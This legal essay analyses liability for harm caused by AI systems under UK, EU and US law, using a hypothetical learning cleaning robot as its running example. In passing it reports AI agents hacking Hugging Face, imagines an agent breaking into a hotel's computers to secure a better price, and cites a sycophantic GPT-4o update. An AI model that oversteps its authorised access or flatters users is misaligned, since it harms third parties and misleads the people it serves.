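England has no equivalent of recital 32, so foreseeability is likely to matter more there, especially in negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement is guidance and does not bind courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

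The taskforce started from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). Pinsent Masons quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A claimant in negligence must still show a lack of reasonable care, so this cannot mean that every foreseeable accident leads to liability in negligence.

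If unpredictability alone made an act unforeseeable, the exception would cover every system that met the taskforce's draft definition of AI. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, that definition relied partly on an unpredictable relationship between a system's input and output. The words "of the kind" avoid this by adopting the approach in *Hughes*, although *Hughes* concerned the kind of harm and the taskforce refers to the kind of act. If a robot injured a child through a manoeuvre unlike any that its maker had seen, the harm would be foreseeable but the act might not be. A court following *Hughes* should give more weight to the harm.

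According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, whether an act is foreseeable depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, its autonomy, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Autonomy can support an argument for or against foreseeability. A robot that chooses its own routes is harder to predict, but its maker knows that nobody will be watching when it chooses a bad one.

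The taskforce expects courts to adapt existing doctrines to AI incrementally and by analogy, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. A judge could therefore treat a learning robot much as Lord Reid treated the paraffin lamp, as a known danger that caused harm in a surprising way.

The taskforce is more protective of companies when people misuse AI. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for what bad actors do with a system unless the system was obviously dangerous. The distinction reflects an old reluctance to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong. The maker of a learning robot cannot argue in the same way that the robot's behaviour broke the chain of causation, because the robot is not a person.

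### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has put part of this reasoning into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as Baker Botts notes. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

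The bill did not include these exceptions at first. The version in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) had only the ban and a definition of AI, and applied to those who "developed or used" a system. The legislature later added people who modify AI, so the ban also covers a business that fine-tunes a model. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to a Senate analysis from the California Legislature (2025).

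The robot's maker therefore could not avoid liability in California by arguing that the robot learned on its own to ignore children. The maker could still argue that reasonable testing would not have revealed the danger. Both arguments rely on much of the same evidence, since in each the company would explain how the robot learned. Judges will have to let the jury consider that evidence for the argument about testing but not for the other, which may be difficult.

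AB 316 also does not create a new right to compensation. The family must still prove negligence, a defect or some other recognised wrong. The statute would not bar OpenAI's main argument in *Raine*, which blames the user's misuse rather than the model's autonomy. It most clearly addresses Scherer's worry about superseding causes, since a company can no longer use the machine's independence alone as a defence. The statute does not help the claimant if the company can show that the kind of harm was unforeseeable.

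### Proposals in Congress

A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would go further than California. It would set safety requirements for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

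"Unintended" is much broader than "foreseeable". Developers almost never intend their models to injure people, so an ordinary reading would cover accidents they expected and ones nobody could have imagined. Unless the final text added a defence, a developer could not avoid liability by proving that its model's action was unforeseeable.

The Act also covers only harm to third parties. If someone asks an AI agent to book a hotel and it breaks into the hotel's computers to get a better price, the hotel is plainly a third party. The customer probably is not, and might have to rely on state law. The maker of an ordinary cleaning robot would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act is about frontier AI.

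Other proposals concern AI agents that harm third parties. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

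Altman raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. After that public incident, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that hacking by its agents was an unforeseeable kind of harm. If similar hacking happened again, a rule like the SAFE AI Act's would mainly help the victim by removing the need to prove carelessness. The rule would matter most to the first victim of a kind of harm nobody had anticipated, who would probably lose a negligence case.

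## The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

A manufacturer that cannot win on foreseeability may still be able to use the development-risk defence, under which it is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence matters only once the family has proved that the cleaning robot was defective and hurt their child. The company then has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

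The defence in Article 7(e) of the 1985 Directive depends on the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's 2024 Directive refers to the "objective" state of knowledge and adds the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. It is also stricter on proof than the later-defect defence, for which a company need only show that the defect was probably absent at sale. Article 11(1)(e) does not include the word "probable", so the company must meet the ordinary standard of proof in national law, which is high in many EU countries.

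Support for strict liability in Europe grew after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In 1978 a British royal commission under Lord Pearson warned that victims of another such disaster could go uncompensated if the law excused undiscoverable defects. The British government still pressed for the defence, and the 1985 Directive included it but let each country leave it out.

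A correction published in May 2026 closed the one-day gap between the two directives, so the new version of the defence applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

### The most advanced accessible knowledge

The United Kingdom wrote the defence into its 1987 Act in different words. Section 4(1)(e) protects a producer if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission thought this would excuse any company that knew at least as much as its competitors, which is close to a negligence standard. It took the UK to the Court of Justice.

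In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the court held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge in existence, whatever the usual practice in the industry. The law presumes that the producer has this knowledge, so a company cannot escape liability by proving that its own engineers were unaware of the danger. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Commission lost because English courts could interpret the Act consistently with this standard, and the Commission had not shown that any court had failed to do so.

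Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, used two examples to illustrate when research is accessible. He thought a manufacturer should know what an American university researcher publishes in an international English-language journal, but that it would be unfair to expect it to know what an academic in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a purely local journal. Online archives and machine translation have since made that exception much narrower.

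Tesauro also thought that a single dissenting expert could be enough to make a risk known, but the court did not adopt this view. This rule would be demanding for AI companies, because researchers publish so many warnings about AI that someone has probably predicted almost any failure. A court could reasonably require the warning to include enough evidence or detail for a company to look for the defect.

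A lack of earlier accidents does not establish the defence. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), a 12-year-old boy was fastening a sleeping bag to a pushchair when an elastic strap sprang back and its buckle damaged his eye. Mothercare pointed out that nobody had reported a similar accident. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence because a simple test would have revealed the danger, and it doubted that accident records were scientific or technical knowledge. A robot maker would likewise need to do more than show that no child had been hurt before.

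Companies hold much of the most advanced knowledge about AI. The English judge in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) gave unpublished research kept in one company's laboratory as an example of inaccessible knowledge. On that view, a small robot maker is not presumed to know what a large competitor found in secret tests.

The defence should fail if the company's own engineers discovered the defect, because that shows it could be discovered. This holds even though Recital 52 of the new directive disregards "the actual knowledge of the economic operator in question", which, read in isolation, might seem to help a company that found a defect and kept quiet about it.

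### Exploding bottles and infected blood

Sometimes everyone in an industry knows about a danger, but nobody can tell which items have it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided such a case in 1995, after a reusable mineral water bottle exploded, probably because of a hairline crack, and injured a girl. The bottler argued that even the best available inspection could not find every crack.

The court rejected the defence because the industry had long known that reusable bottles could burst. The test was whether anyone could have discovered the danger in the product, not how difficult it was to find in one particular bottle. The court also held that the defence applies only to design defects, so it never covers an individual item that departs from its design.

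In *A v National Blood Authority*, 114 people had contracted hepatitis C from transfusions. When the first of them were infected in 1988, doctors knew that some donated blood carried a form of hepatitis other than A or B, but had no test for it. Britain began screening donations in 1991. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective and that the defence failed, because the authorities knew of the risk even though they could not detect the infection in a particular bag. In his view, the defence could cover an individual faulty item only until knowledge of that kind of fault became accessible.

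An Amsterdam court had reached a different result in *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999). A patient contracted HIV from blood whose donor had become infected too recently for the available tests to detect the virus. The court found the blood defective but accepted the defence, even though the danger of HIV in blood was well known. Burton considered this decision but did not follow it.

The German and English approach better fits the wording of both directives, which refer to whether someone could discover the defect. Neither directive excuses a company because it could not remove a danger it knew about. If the robot's maker knows that retraining sometimes makes robots worse at noticing children, it cannot rely on the defence just because engineers cannot fully prevent this. However, the Dutch decision shows that "discovered" can also mean "found in this item", and the Court of Justice has never chosen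 between the two meanings.

### Knowledge at sale "or" during control

The 2024 Directive does not make clear when the defect must have been undiscoverable. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

Suppose the company sells the robots in March 2027 and can update them until 2031. In June 2029 researchers publish the first method that can reveal a defect in how the robots learn. The defect injures one child in May 2028 and another in May 2030.

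| Reading of Article 11(1)(e) | Injury in May 2028 | Injury in May 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The company need only prove that the defect was undiscoverable at sale | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |
| The defect must have been undiscoverable until control ended in 2031 | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| The defect must have been undiscoverable until the injury, if the company still had control | Defence succeeds | Defence fails |

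The first reading follows the ordinary meaning of "or", but it makes the added words redundant. Knowledge rarely disappears, so a company that can prove a defect was undiscoverable throughout its period of control can also prove that it was undiscoverable at sale. Oddly, the reading would also let a company that introduced a fault in a 2029 update argue that nobody could have discovered the fault in 2027, since it did not yet exist.

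Recital 52 counts against this reading because it mentions only the period of control, but it is not conclusive, since recital 59 repeats the "or" from the article. Read literally, recital 52 might support the second reading. That reading would make the company pay for the 2028 injury because of research published a year later, which is hard to reconcile with recital 52's stated aim of sharing risk fairly.

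The third reading, that "or" distinguishes between kinds of product, is the most convincing. A kettle leaves the manufacturer's control at sale, so the court considers what was known on that date. For a robot that still receives updates, the court considers what was known during the period of control, up to the injury. Article 7(2)(e) uses a similar structure to set the date for judging defectiveness. No court has yet ruled on this.

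Even the third reading can be harsh on the company. If the researchers publish on Monday and the robot injures a child on Tuesday, the defect was discoverable before the injury, and the directive gives the company no time to develop a repair. A court might soften this by deciding that knowledge becomes accessible only once a diligent manufacturer has had time to find and understand it.

### Why Article 11(2) does not remove this defence

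Article 11(2) of the 2024 Directive begins "By way of derogation from paragraph 1, point (c)", and point (c) contains only the later-defect defence. The development-risk defence is in point (e). The text therefore does not support the suggestion in some law-firm summaries that manufacturers can no longer use the development-risk defence for software they control.

The confusion is understandable because, under recital 50, manufacturers should remain liable for defects that later arise from software within their control. However, that sentence explains the limit on the later-defect defence, not the defence in point (e). The legislators added the period of control to point (e). That addition would make little sense if point (e) never covered software within a manufacturer's control, since the ability to supply software updates is one of the main ways a manufacturer keeps control.

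For example, if the company sent out an update with a fault that no existing method could have revealed, it would lose the later-defect defence but could still use this one.

A company can also use this defence for a missing update if nobody could have discovered the danger before it injured someone. The defence fails if the research literature had already described the danger, even if the company's engineers never read about it.

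### The general hazard or the particular behaviour

For a robot that learned its dangerous behaviour, the result may depend on what had to be undiscoverable. Engineers have long known the general hazard. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used a cleaning robot as their main example. They discussed how it might knock over a vase to clean faster, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. They also warned that habits learned in one place might be dangerous in another.

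The family would compare the robot with infected blood. The company knew that some robots would learn dangerous habits, and not knowing which ones is no more of an excuse than the blood authority's not knowing which bags were infected. A learning robot differs from a cracked bottle because every unit has the same learning algorithm. This difference helps the family, because the company could have studied the source of the danger before selling any robots.

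The company would reply that the earlier cases involved much more specific knowledge. Bottlers knew that glass could crack, and doctors knew that blood could carry hepatitis, whereas "learning systems can go wrong" is a warning about a whole technology. Every drug company knows that a new medicine may have unknown side effects, yet the defence is meant to cover a particular side effect that was undiscoverable. If general awareness were enough to defeat the defence, it would hardly ever apply to AI or medicines, and Article 11(1)(e) does not exclude either.

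A court could settle this by considering whether researchers or engineers already knew of the type of failure. If a robot gradually stops treating small, slow objects as obstacles, that is a recognisable type of failure, and a company could test for it. The defence should therefore fail, even if the company could not predict that a soft toy in one family's hallway would cause the failure. The defence would be more likely to succeed if a new kind of lamp interfered with the robot's sensors in a way that no scientist had described, and the robot learned from the corrupted signals to speed up near people.

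How the family describes the defect also matters. If they say it is the lack of a fixed rule that stops the motors near a person, an engineer could have discovered it on the day of sale by examining the design. The company would prefer to say the defect is the habit itself. The family's description fits recital 32 well, but it would not help them in the lamp example if the interference also disabled the sensor that such a rule depended on.

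Engineers can find dangerous behaviour by testing what a system does, so a defect may be discoverable even though nobody can read a neural network's weights. OpenAI did not test its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, although Ethan Perez and colleagues had published tests for it in 2022. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and linked it to training on human preferences. If the update had injured someone and the 2024 Directive had applied, OpenAI would have struggled to show that the defect was undiscoverable with existing knowledge.

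Some failures are so rare that a reasonable test before release would miss them. If each robot has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of learning to ignore children, a company that tests 100 robots for a year has about a 0.5% chance of seeing the failure. Once 100,000 robots are in use, the chance that at least one develops it within a year is more than 99%. The robots' records may therefore reveal a defect that was practically undiscoverable at sale.

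The company might cite *Abouzaid* and argue that such records are not scientific or technical knowledge. The family could answer that the methods for analysing the records are such knowledge. On the third reading of Article 11(1)(e), the company would lose the defence for later injuries if known methods, applied to data within its reach, would have revealed the danger. The outcome is less clear if the company chose not to collect the data. The objective standard suggests that this choice should not help it, but the directive does not expressly require manufacturers to monitor their products.

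### The dispute over abolishing the defence for AI

In 2019 a European Commission expert group on liability for new technologies recommended removing the defence for digital products that producers continue to update. The group reasoned that a producer should not benefit from the defence when it could predict that unforeseen developments might occur, even if it could not predict the specific defect. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna and a member of the group, has also argued for restricting the defence.

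Critics of the defence argue that, if it succeeds, the injured child bears the loss from a danger that the company created and profited from. The company can spread that cost over the price of every robot, while the family had no way to study the danger. The defence is also hard to reconcile with strict liability, since it excuses the manufacturer for a reason that resembles lack of fault.

Industry groups have supported the defence mainly by arguing that companies cannot price or insure a danger nobody knows about. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, made the fullest economic case in a 2004 study for the Commission. It concluded that the defence was an important part of the directive's balance between innovation and consumer protection. It argued that without the defence, companies in high-technology sectors would struggle to find reasonably priced insurance and would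 divert money from research.

The study is weaker evidence for products that learn after sale, because when it was done, few manufacturers could monitor or change a product in a customer's home. A company can now use its robots' records to estimate how many will cause injuries, and buy insurance based on that estimate.

The insurance argument is stronger when one mistake reaches every robot at once. Suppose robots that learn independently cause an average of five injuries a year. The actual number will usually be between one and nine. Now suppose instead that each year there is a 5% chance of a faulty update that injures 100 people. The average is still five, but in most years nobody is hurt, and in a bad year the insurer faces 100 claims at once. The insurer must hold more money in reserve for a bad year and will charge more for cover. But the company chose to update every robot at once,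 and it could reduce the risk by releasing the update to a few hundred robots first.

The EU kept the defence for all kinds of product, including AI, and extended the period for which courts consider what could have been discovered. On the third reading, this is a reasonable compromise. The defence protects the company from liability for dangers that science could not yet detect, but the company has to keep up with science for as long as it controls the product.

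### National exceptions

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have required every EU country to allow the defence. The final directive restored the countries' right to depart from it, in two ways.

Article 18(1) lets a country keep existing rules that exclude the defence. Under the 1985 Directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products derived from the human body, such as blood. If Finland keeps its rule, a family in Helsinki could win a case over an undiscoverable defect in a robot, while a family in Munich with the same robot and update would lose.

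A country that wants to keep such a rule must send its text to the Commission by 9 December 2026. The directive does not specify a consequence for missing this deadline. In *CIA Security* (1996), the Court of Justice held that a country could not enforce technical rules against companies if it had not notified the Commission of those rules under a different directive. That directive made countries wait before adopting their rules, so that the Commission and other countries could object. In *Enichem Base* (1989), where the law required only that countries inform the Commission, failing to do so did not invalidate the national rule. Article 18(1) is closer to *Enichem Base*, because it concerns existing rules and has no waiting period. A late notice would therefore probably not restore the defence in court, though the Commission could still sue the country over it.

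Article 18(2) lets a country introduce new exceptions, but only for specific categories of product. Each exception must serve a public interest and be proportionate. The country must notify the Commission and then wait six months, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. That opinion is not binding, according to recital 59.

A country could use this power to remove the defence for some AI products. "All AI systems" might be too broad to count as a specific category, because it would cover both surgical robots and programs that recommend films. An exception for AI medical devices that continue to learn would be easier to justify, since recital 59 lists public health as a legitimate aim. A company that failed to persuade the Commission could still challenge the exception as disproportionate in a national court.

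The directive also preserves special national liability systems that existed on 30 July 1985. The best-known is in Germany's Medicines Act of 1976, which was passed after the thalidomide disaster and makes drug companies liable for some harmful effects that nobody could have discovered. An AI app that recommends doses is not a medicine, so a patient injured by its advice would probably have to rely on the general rules.

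### American state-of-the-art rules

American lawyers usually discuss undiscoverable dangers under the heading "state of the art". Courts have used the phrase to mean ordinary industry practice, the best available technology, or the limits of scientific knowledge. Only the last meaning closely resembles the EU defence.

In most US states, whether the defect could have been discovered comes up when the claimant tries to prove the defect, so no separate defence is needed. Under the Restatement (Third), an undiscoverable danger is usually not a design or warning defect, because both require a foreseeable risk. The American claimant therefore tends to have to prove that the risk was foreseeable, whereas in Europe the manufacturer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

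New Jersey briefly took a much stricter approach. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), its Supreme Court held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn of dangers they said nobody could have known about. It reasoned that the companies could spread the cost and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the court confined *Beshada* to its facts. It required a drug company to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, but made the company prove when the information became available.

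Some US states have written the defence into statute. In Missouri, a manufacturer has a complete defence to a strict liability claim for failure to warn if it proves that, when the product was sold, nobody knew of the danger and the danger "could not reasonably be discovered". The word "reasonably" makes this easier to prove than the European defence. Only knowledge available at the time of sale counts, so what emerges while a company is still updating a robot does not defeat the defence. Iowa's statute protects products that conformed to the state of the art when they were designed and made, but preserves the duty to warn about dangers discovered later.

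Manufacturing defects are different, because a manufacturer is liable for a departure from its design even if no inspection could have found it. The Supreme Court of Illinois applied similar reasoning to blood in *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), where a patient alleged that she had caught hepatitis from a transfusion. The court reached much the same answer as Burton did, holding that the hospital's inability to detect the virus was no defence. The state legislature responded by protecting blood suppliers from strict liability, and almost every state now has a similar law.

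### The English defence and the Law Commission's plans

English courts still apply the defence in the 1987 Act. The defence depends on what was known at "the relevant time", which for a manufacturer is when it supplied the product. If the robot's maker supplied it in 2027 and scientists discovered the danger in 2029, the maker could rely on the defence even if it kept sending updates until the child was hurt in 2030. The family might sue in negligence instead, arguing that a careful company would have acted on the discovery.

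The problem is worse when an update introduces the danger. If the relevant time is the original sale, the court would have to consider whether anyone could have discovered in 2027 a fault that the company created in 2029. Treating the update as a separate supply would give a sensible date, but that argument is difficult because it is unclear how the Act treats downloaded software.

The Law Commission's review covers whether the defence needs amending because companies can update some products repeatedly, according to its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), as quoted by Freshfields. Its provisional proposals of October 2026, summarised in its *Product liability*, would keep the existing defences but update them to work effectively for digital products. This is a change from 1977, when it recommended strict liability without a development-risk defence.

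The Law Commission also proposes to treat software as a product and a download as a supply. If the law treated every update as a supply, courts could ask whether anyone could have discovered the defect when the company released the faulty version. That would cover faults introduced by an update, but it would still excuse a company that sent no update after scientists discovered a fault in a version it had already released. To cover that case, Parliament would have to adopt something like the EU's period of control.

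The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The present defence would still apply to robots sold in England before any resulting Act took effect, however many updates they later received, unless the Act covered products already in use.

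## Proving a defect in a system that has since changed

A court can decide whether the cleaning robot was defective only if it can find out how the robot behaved when it hit the child. Suppose the accident happens in May 2030 and the trial begins two years later. By then the company has sent out a dozen more updates and the robot has overwritten its memory of the hallway many times, so an expert who examines it in 2032 won't find the same software and memory it had at the time of the accident.

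The families suing in California over GPT-4o already face this problem. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, while their cases were pending. The company may well have kept the weights, but the families can no longer ask the model the same questions through the app. Even with the original model, they might get different answers, because a chatbot's wording is partly random.

### Reconstructing the accident

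| What someone has to keep | Who usually holds it | What a court can still infer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version: the weights and program code in use at the time | The manufacturer, or a customer that fine-tuned the model | Tests of the nearest surviving version show whether the behaviour was likely |
| Stored memory and anything the unit had learned | The robot itself, or the provider's servers | An old backup, or a new unit put through similar experiences, shows what it could have learned |
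| Settings, including any system prompt | The manufacturer, the deployer or the owner | Manuals and other customers' settings narrow the possibilities |
| Inputs, such as camera images or the user's messages | The robot, the provider or the user | Witnesses, injuries, home cameras and screenshots fill some gaps |
| Random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices | Whoever ran the model | Repeated runs show how often the behaviour occurs |
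| Update history | The manufacturer; the owner's app may show part of it | Release notes and other owners' complaints suggest when the behaviour began |

Keeping the random seed does not guarantee an exact repeat. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab switched off a language model's random choices and gave it the same prompt 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, because the server's arithmetic varied slightly with the number of requests it handled together. After they rewrote the calculations, all 1,000 answers matched. Few companies are likely to have been running their products this way when an accident happened.

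Reproducing the exact failure is often unnecessary. An expert can run the preserved model and the version before it thousands of times on similar inputs and count each one's failures. In an earlier example, the updated robot hit a child 20 times in every million crossings, and the previous version did so 10 times. If the update added collisions without preventing any, the chance that it caused a particular collision is 10 in 20, or 50%.

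English courts require a probability of more than 50%. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), women who blamed newer contraceptive pills for their blood clots accepted that they had to show the pills more than doubled the risk, and they lost because the evidence did not show this. The family with the robot can avoid this difficulty by arguing that the robot as a whole was unsafe, instead of blaming one update. Under the 2024 Directive, they may not need to identify the faulty version, since the manufacturer is responsible for every version within its control.

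Courts can also infer a defect by ruling out other explanations. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a mountain bike's handlebar broke and the rider was hurt. The supplier said the fall had broken the handlebar. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the handlebar was defective, even though the rider had not shown exactly what was wrong with it. The same reasoning could work for the robot, but the family would have to rule out more explanations, including dirty sensors, an unusual setting and a fault in the home network.

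### How Article 9 opens the company's records

The family can gather some evidence before suing. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled users of connected products to much of the data those products generate. The General Data Protection Regulation also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which would usually include their conversations with a chatbot.

Once the family has sued, Article 9 of the 2024 Directive lets them ask the court to order disclosure if they present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. A hospital record, an app notice showing an update nine days before the accident and similar complaints from other owners would probably be enough. The directive does not define "plausible", but it must mean less than proof, because disclosure is meant to help claimants find proof.

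The company must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Under recital 42, this can include documents that the company has to create by compiling or classifying the evidence it has, such as a table of collision rates for each version. The family could not interpret a file of several billion weights, but a court can require the company to present evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate.

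It is less clear whether the court could order the company to run the old model and report the results. The recital refers to compiling "available evidence", and running the model would create new evidence. The family could ask for a copy of the model and have their own expert test it, though the company would probably object that the weights are a trade secret. That objection would not by itself block disclosure, because the court has to weigh both sides' interests and can restrict who sees the material, close part of the hearing or allow redactions.

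The company can also ask the court to order the family to hand over the robot, their camera footage or a user's chat history, if it shows that it needs them to defend itself. Article 9 does not cover records held by anyone outside the lawsuit, such as a cloud host or a customer that fine-tuned the model. Whether the family can get those records depends on national law.

These disclosure rules will change litigation more in some countries than in others. Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive* notes that companies in England and Ireland have long faced onerous disclosure requirements, while many EU countries have had very limited ones.

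### When a court presumes a defect

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lists situations in which the court must presume part of the case unless the defendant proves otherwise.

A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 required. The defendant can respond that it never had the evidence or that the evidence was irrelevant. It can also admit that it failed to disclose the evidence and prove that the robot was safe, for instance by testing a preserved copy of the software in front of an independent expert.

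The presumption also arises if the claimant shows that the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If a robot hit a child, showing that it violated a rule on battery fires would not help the family. The company can respond that the robot complied, that the rule concerned a different danger, or that the robot was safe anyway. The last argument is hard to make if the law required the missing safeguard, because Article 7 treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety required by law.

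Finally, a court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that spins at full speed until it overheats would qualify, but it is less certain that a robot that drives into a child would. The family would say that people expect a robot, at a minimum, to stop for them. The company could reply that the robot was moving normally and misjudged a difficult scene. A chatbot's bad advice is even harder to call an obvious malfunction, since the program runs exactly as it does when the advice is good. Where the presumption applies, the company can rebut it with evidence of another cause, such as a taped-over sensor.

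### Causation and excessive difficulty

Once the family has proved a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A broken wrist is an injury that a robot that does not stop for children would typically cause. The company could rebut the presumption with camera footage showing that the child had fallen before the robot arrived. Parents who blame a chatbot for a suicide would find this presumption harder to use, because suicide usually has several causes and courts have few similar cases for comparison.

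If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, particularly because the case is technically complex, Article 10(4) requires the claimant to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity. The claimant must give reasons for the difficulty but does not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works.

The company can argue that its records are clear enough for an ordinary expert to interpret, so proving a defect is not excessively difficult. It can also argue that a defect is merely possible. If both arguments fail, it can still try to prove that the robot was not defective or that something else hurt the child.

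"Likely" in Article 10(4) is undefined, so how much the provision helps claimants will depend on the country. A German judge normally has to be firmly convinced of a fact, so a claimant with a 60% case would ordinarily lose and might now win. Irish civil courts already accept whatever is more probable than not. If "likely" also means more than 50%, an Irish claimant gains very little.

### Missing logs and the delay of the AI Act

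Logs are automatic records of what a system did. Under recital 46, the presumption of defect for products that break safety rules also covers products that lack logging equipment required by law. The recital was evidently written to answer an objection companies might raise, that logs don't prevent injuries.

The AI Act contains the broadest logging duty. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. A company that needs to repair a dangerous robot quickly should therefore keep a copy of the old software.

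These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in products that already need independent safety checks, such as many medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The 2024 Directive therefore applies for almost a year before a missing log can breach the AI Act, or almost 20 months for products that need those checks. The gap will last longer for some products, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

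The delay removes only one basis for the presumption. Other laws already require some records. For example, new cars in the EU have needed event data recorders since July 2024. These store speed and braking around a crash, but the data may not show why the software acted as it did. A household cleaning robot may never have to keep logs under the AI Act, since many such products are not high-risk.

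A company that deletes its logs after six months, as the AI Act allows, breaks no logging rule and then has no logs "at its disposal" to disclose. The family has three years to sue under the directive, so the company could lawfully delete the evidence long before their time runs out. They could argue that the loss made proof excessively difficult, but they would still need other evidence that a defect was likely. National rules may also help. German courts, for instance, can draw conclusions against a party that culpably destroys evidence.

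### Whether the presumptions reverse the burden of proof

Lawyers for defendants have argued that these rules change who has to prove the case. Henderson Chambers' *Proposed defective products directive* (2022), a barristers' note on the Commission's proposal, listed the rule on complex cases under the heading "Reverse Burden". *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, points out that claimants will sometimes need to show only that a defect was likely.

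In *W v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case about a man who developed multiple sclerosis after a vaccination, the Court of Justice let national judges infer a defect from serious, specific and consistent evidence. But it held that the 1985 Directive did not allow a rule that automatically presumed causation when certain facts were present. Article 10 of the 2024 Directive now contains presumptions of roughly that kind, although defendants can rebut them.

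Critics can also object that a court that presumes both defect and causation may hold a company liable for harm that a defect probably did not cause. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the robot was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect hurt the child. The chance that both are true is 36%, yet the company would lose unless it proved otherwise. A similar problem also arises in English and American civil trials whenever a claimant must prove several separate facts.

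The European Parliament and Council wrote that they wanted to share risk fairly "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". They reply to critics that a true reversal would make the company disprove a defect as soon as someone alleged one. Article 10 always requires the claimant to establish something first. There was also reason to act, because many respondents to the Commission's consultation considered the burden of proof an obstacle to claims, as CMS notes.

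This reply is convincing when the company withheld evidence or broke a safety rule, because the company could have avoided the presumption. It is less convincing for Article 10(4), under which a company that kept and disclosed every record can still face a presumption because its technology is hard to understand. The company may find the robot's behaviour as hard to explain as the family does. The burden then shifts to the company, but only after the family has shown a likely defect or causal link. The company is also better able to meet that burden, since it can preserve and test old versions.

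### American discovery and lost evidence

American claimants have relied on broad disclosure, called discovery, for decades. In federal courts, once a complaint is plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss, each side can demand any relevant, unprivileged material that is proportionate to the case. Unlike Article 9, the federal rules also let claimants subpoena records from cloud hosts and other third parties.

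A company has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Until then it may usually let its systems delete data on schedule, so an injured family has reason to write to the manufacturer quickly. A court can also stop deletion during a case. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by news publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including many it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy, and its duty to keep saving new logs ended that September.

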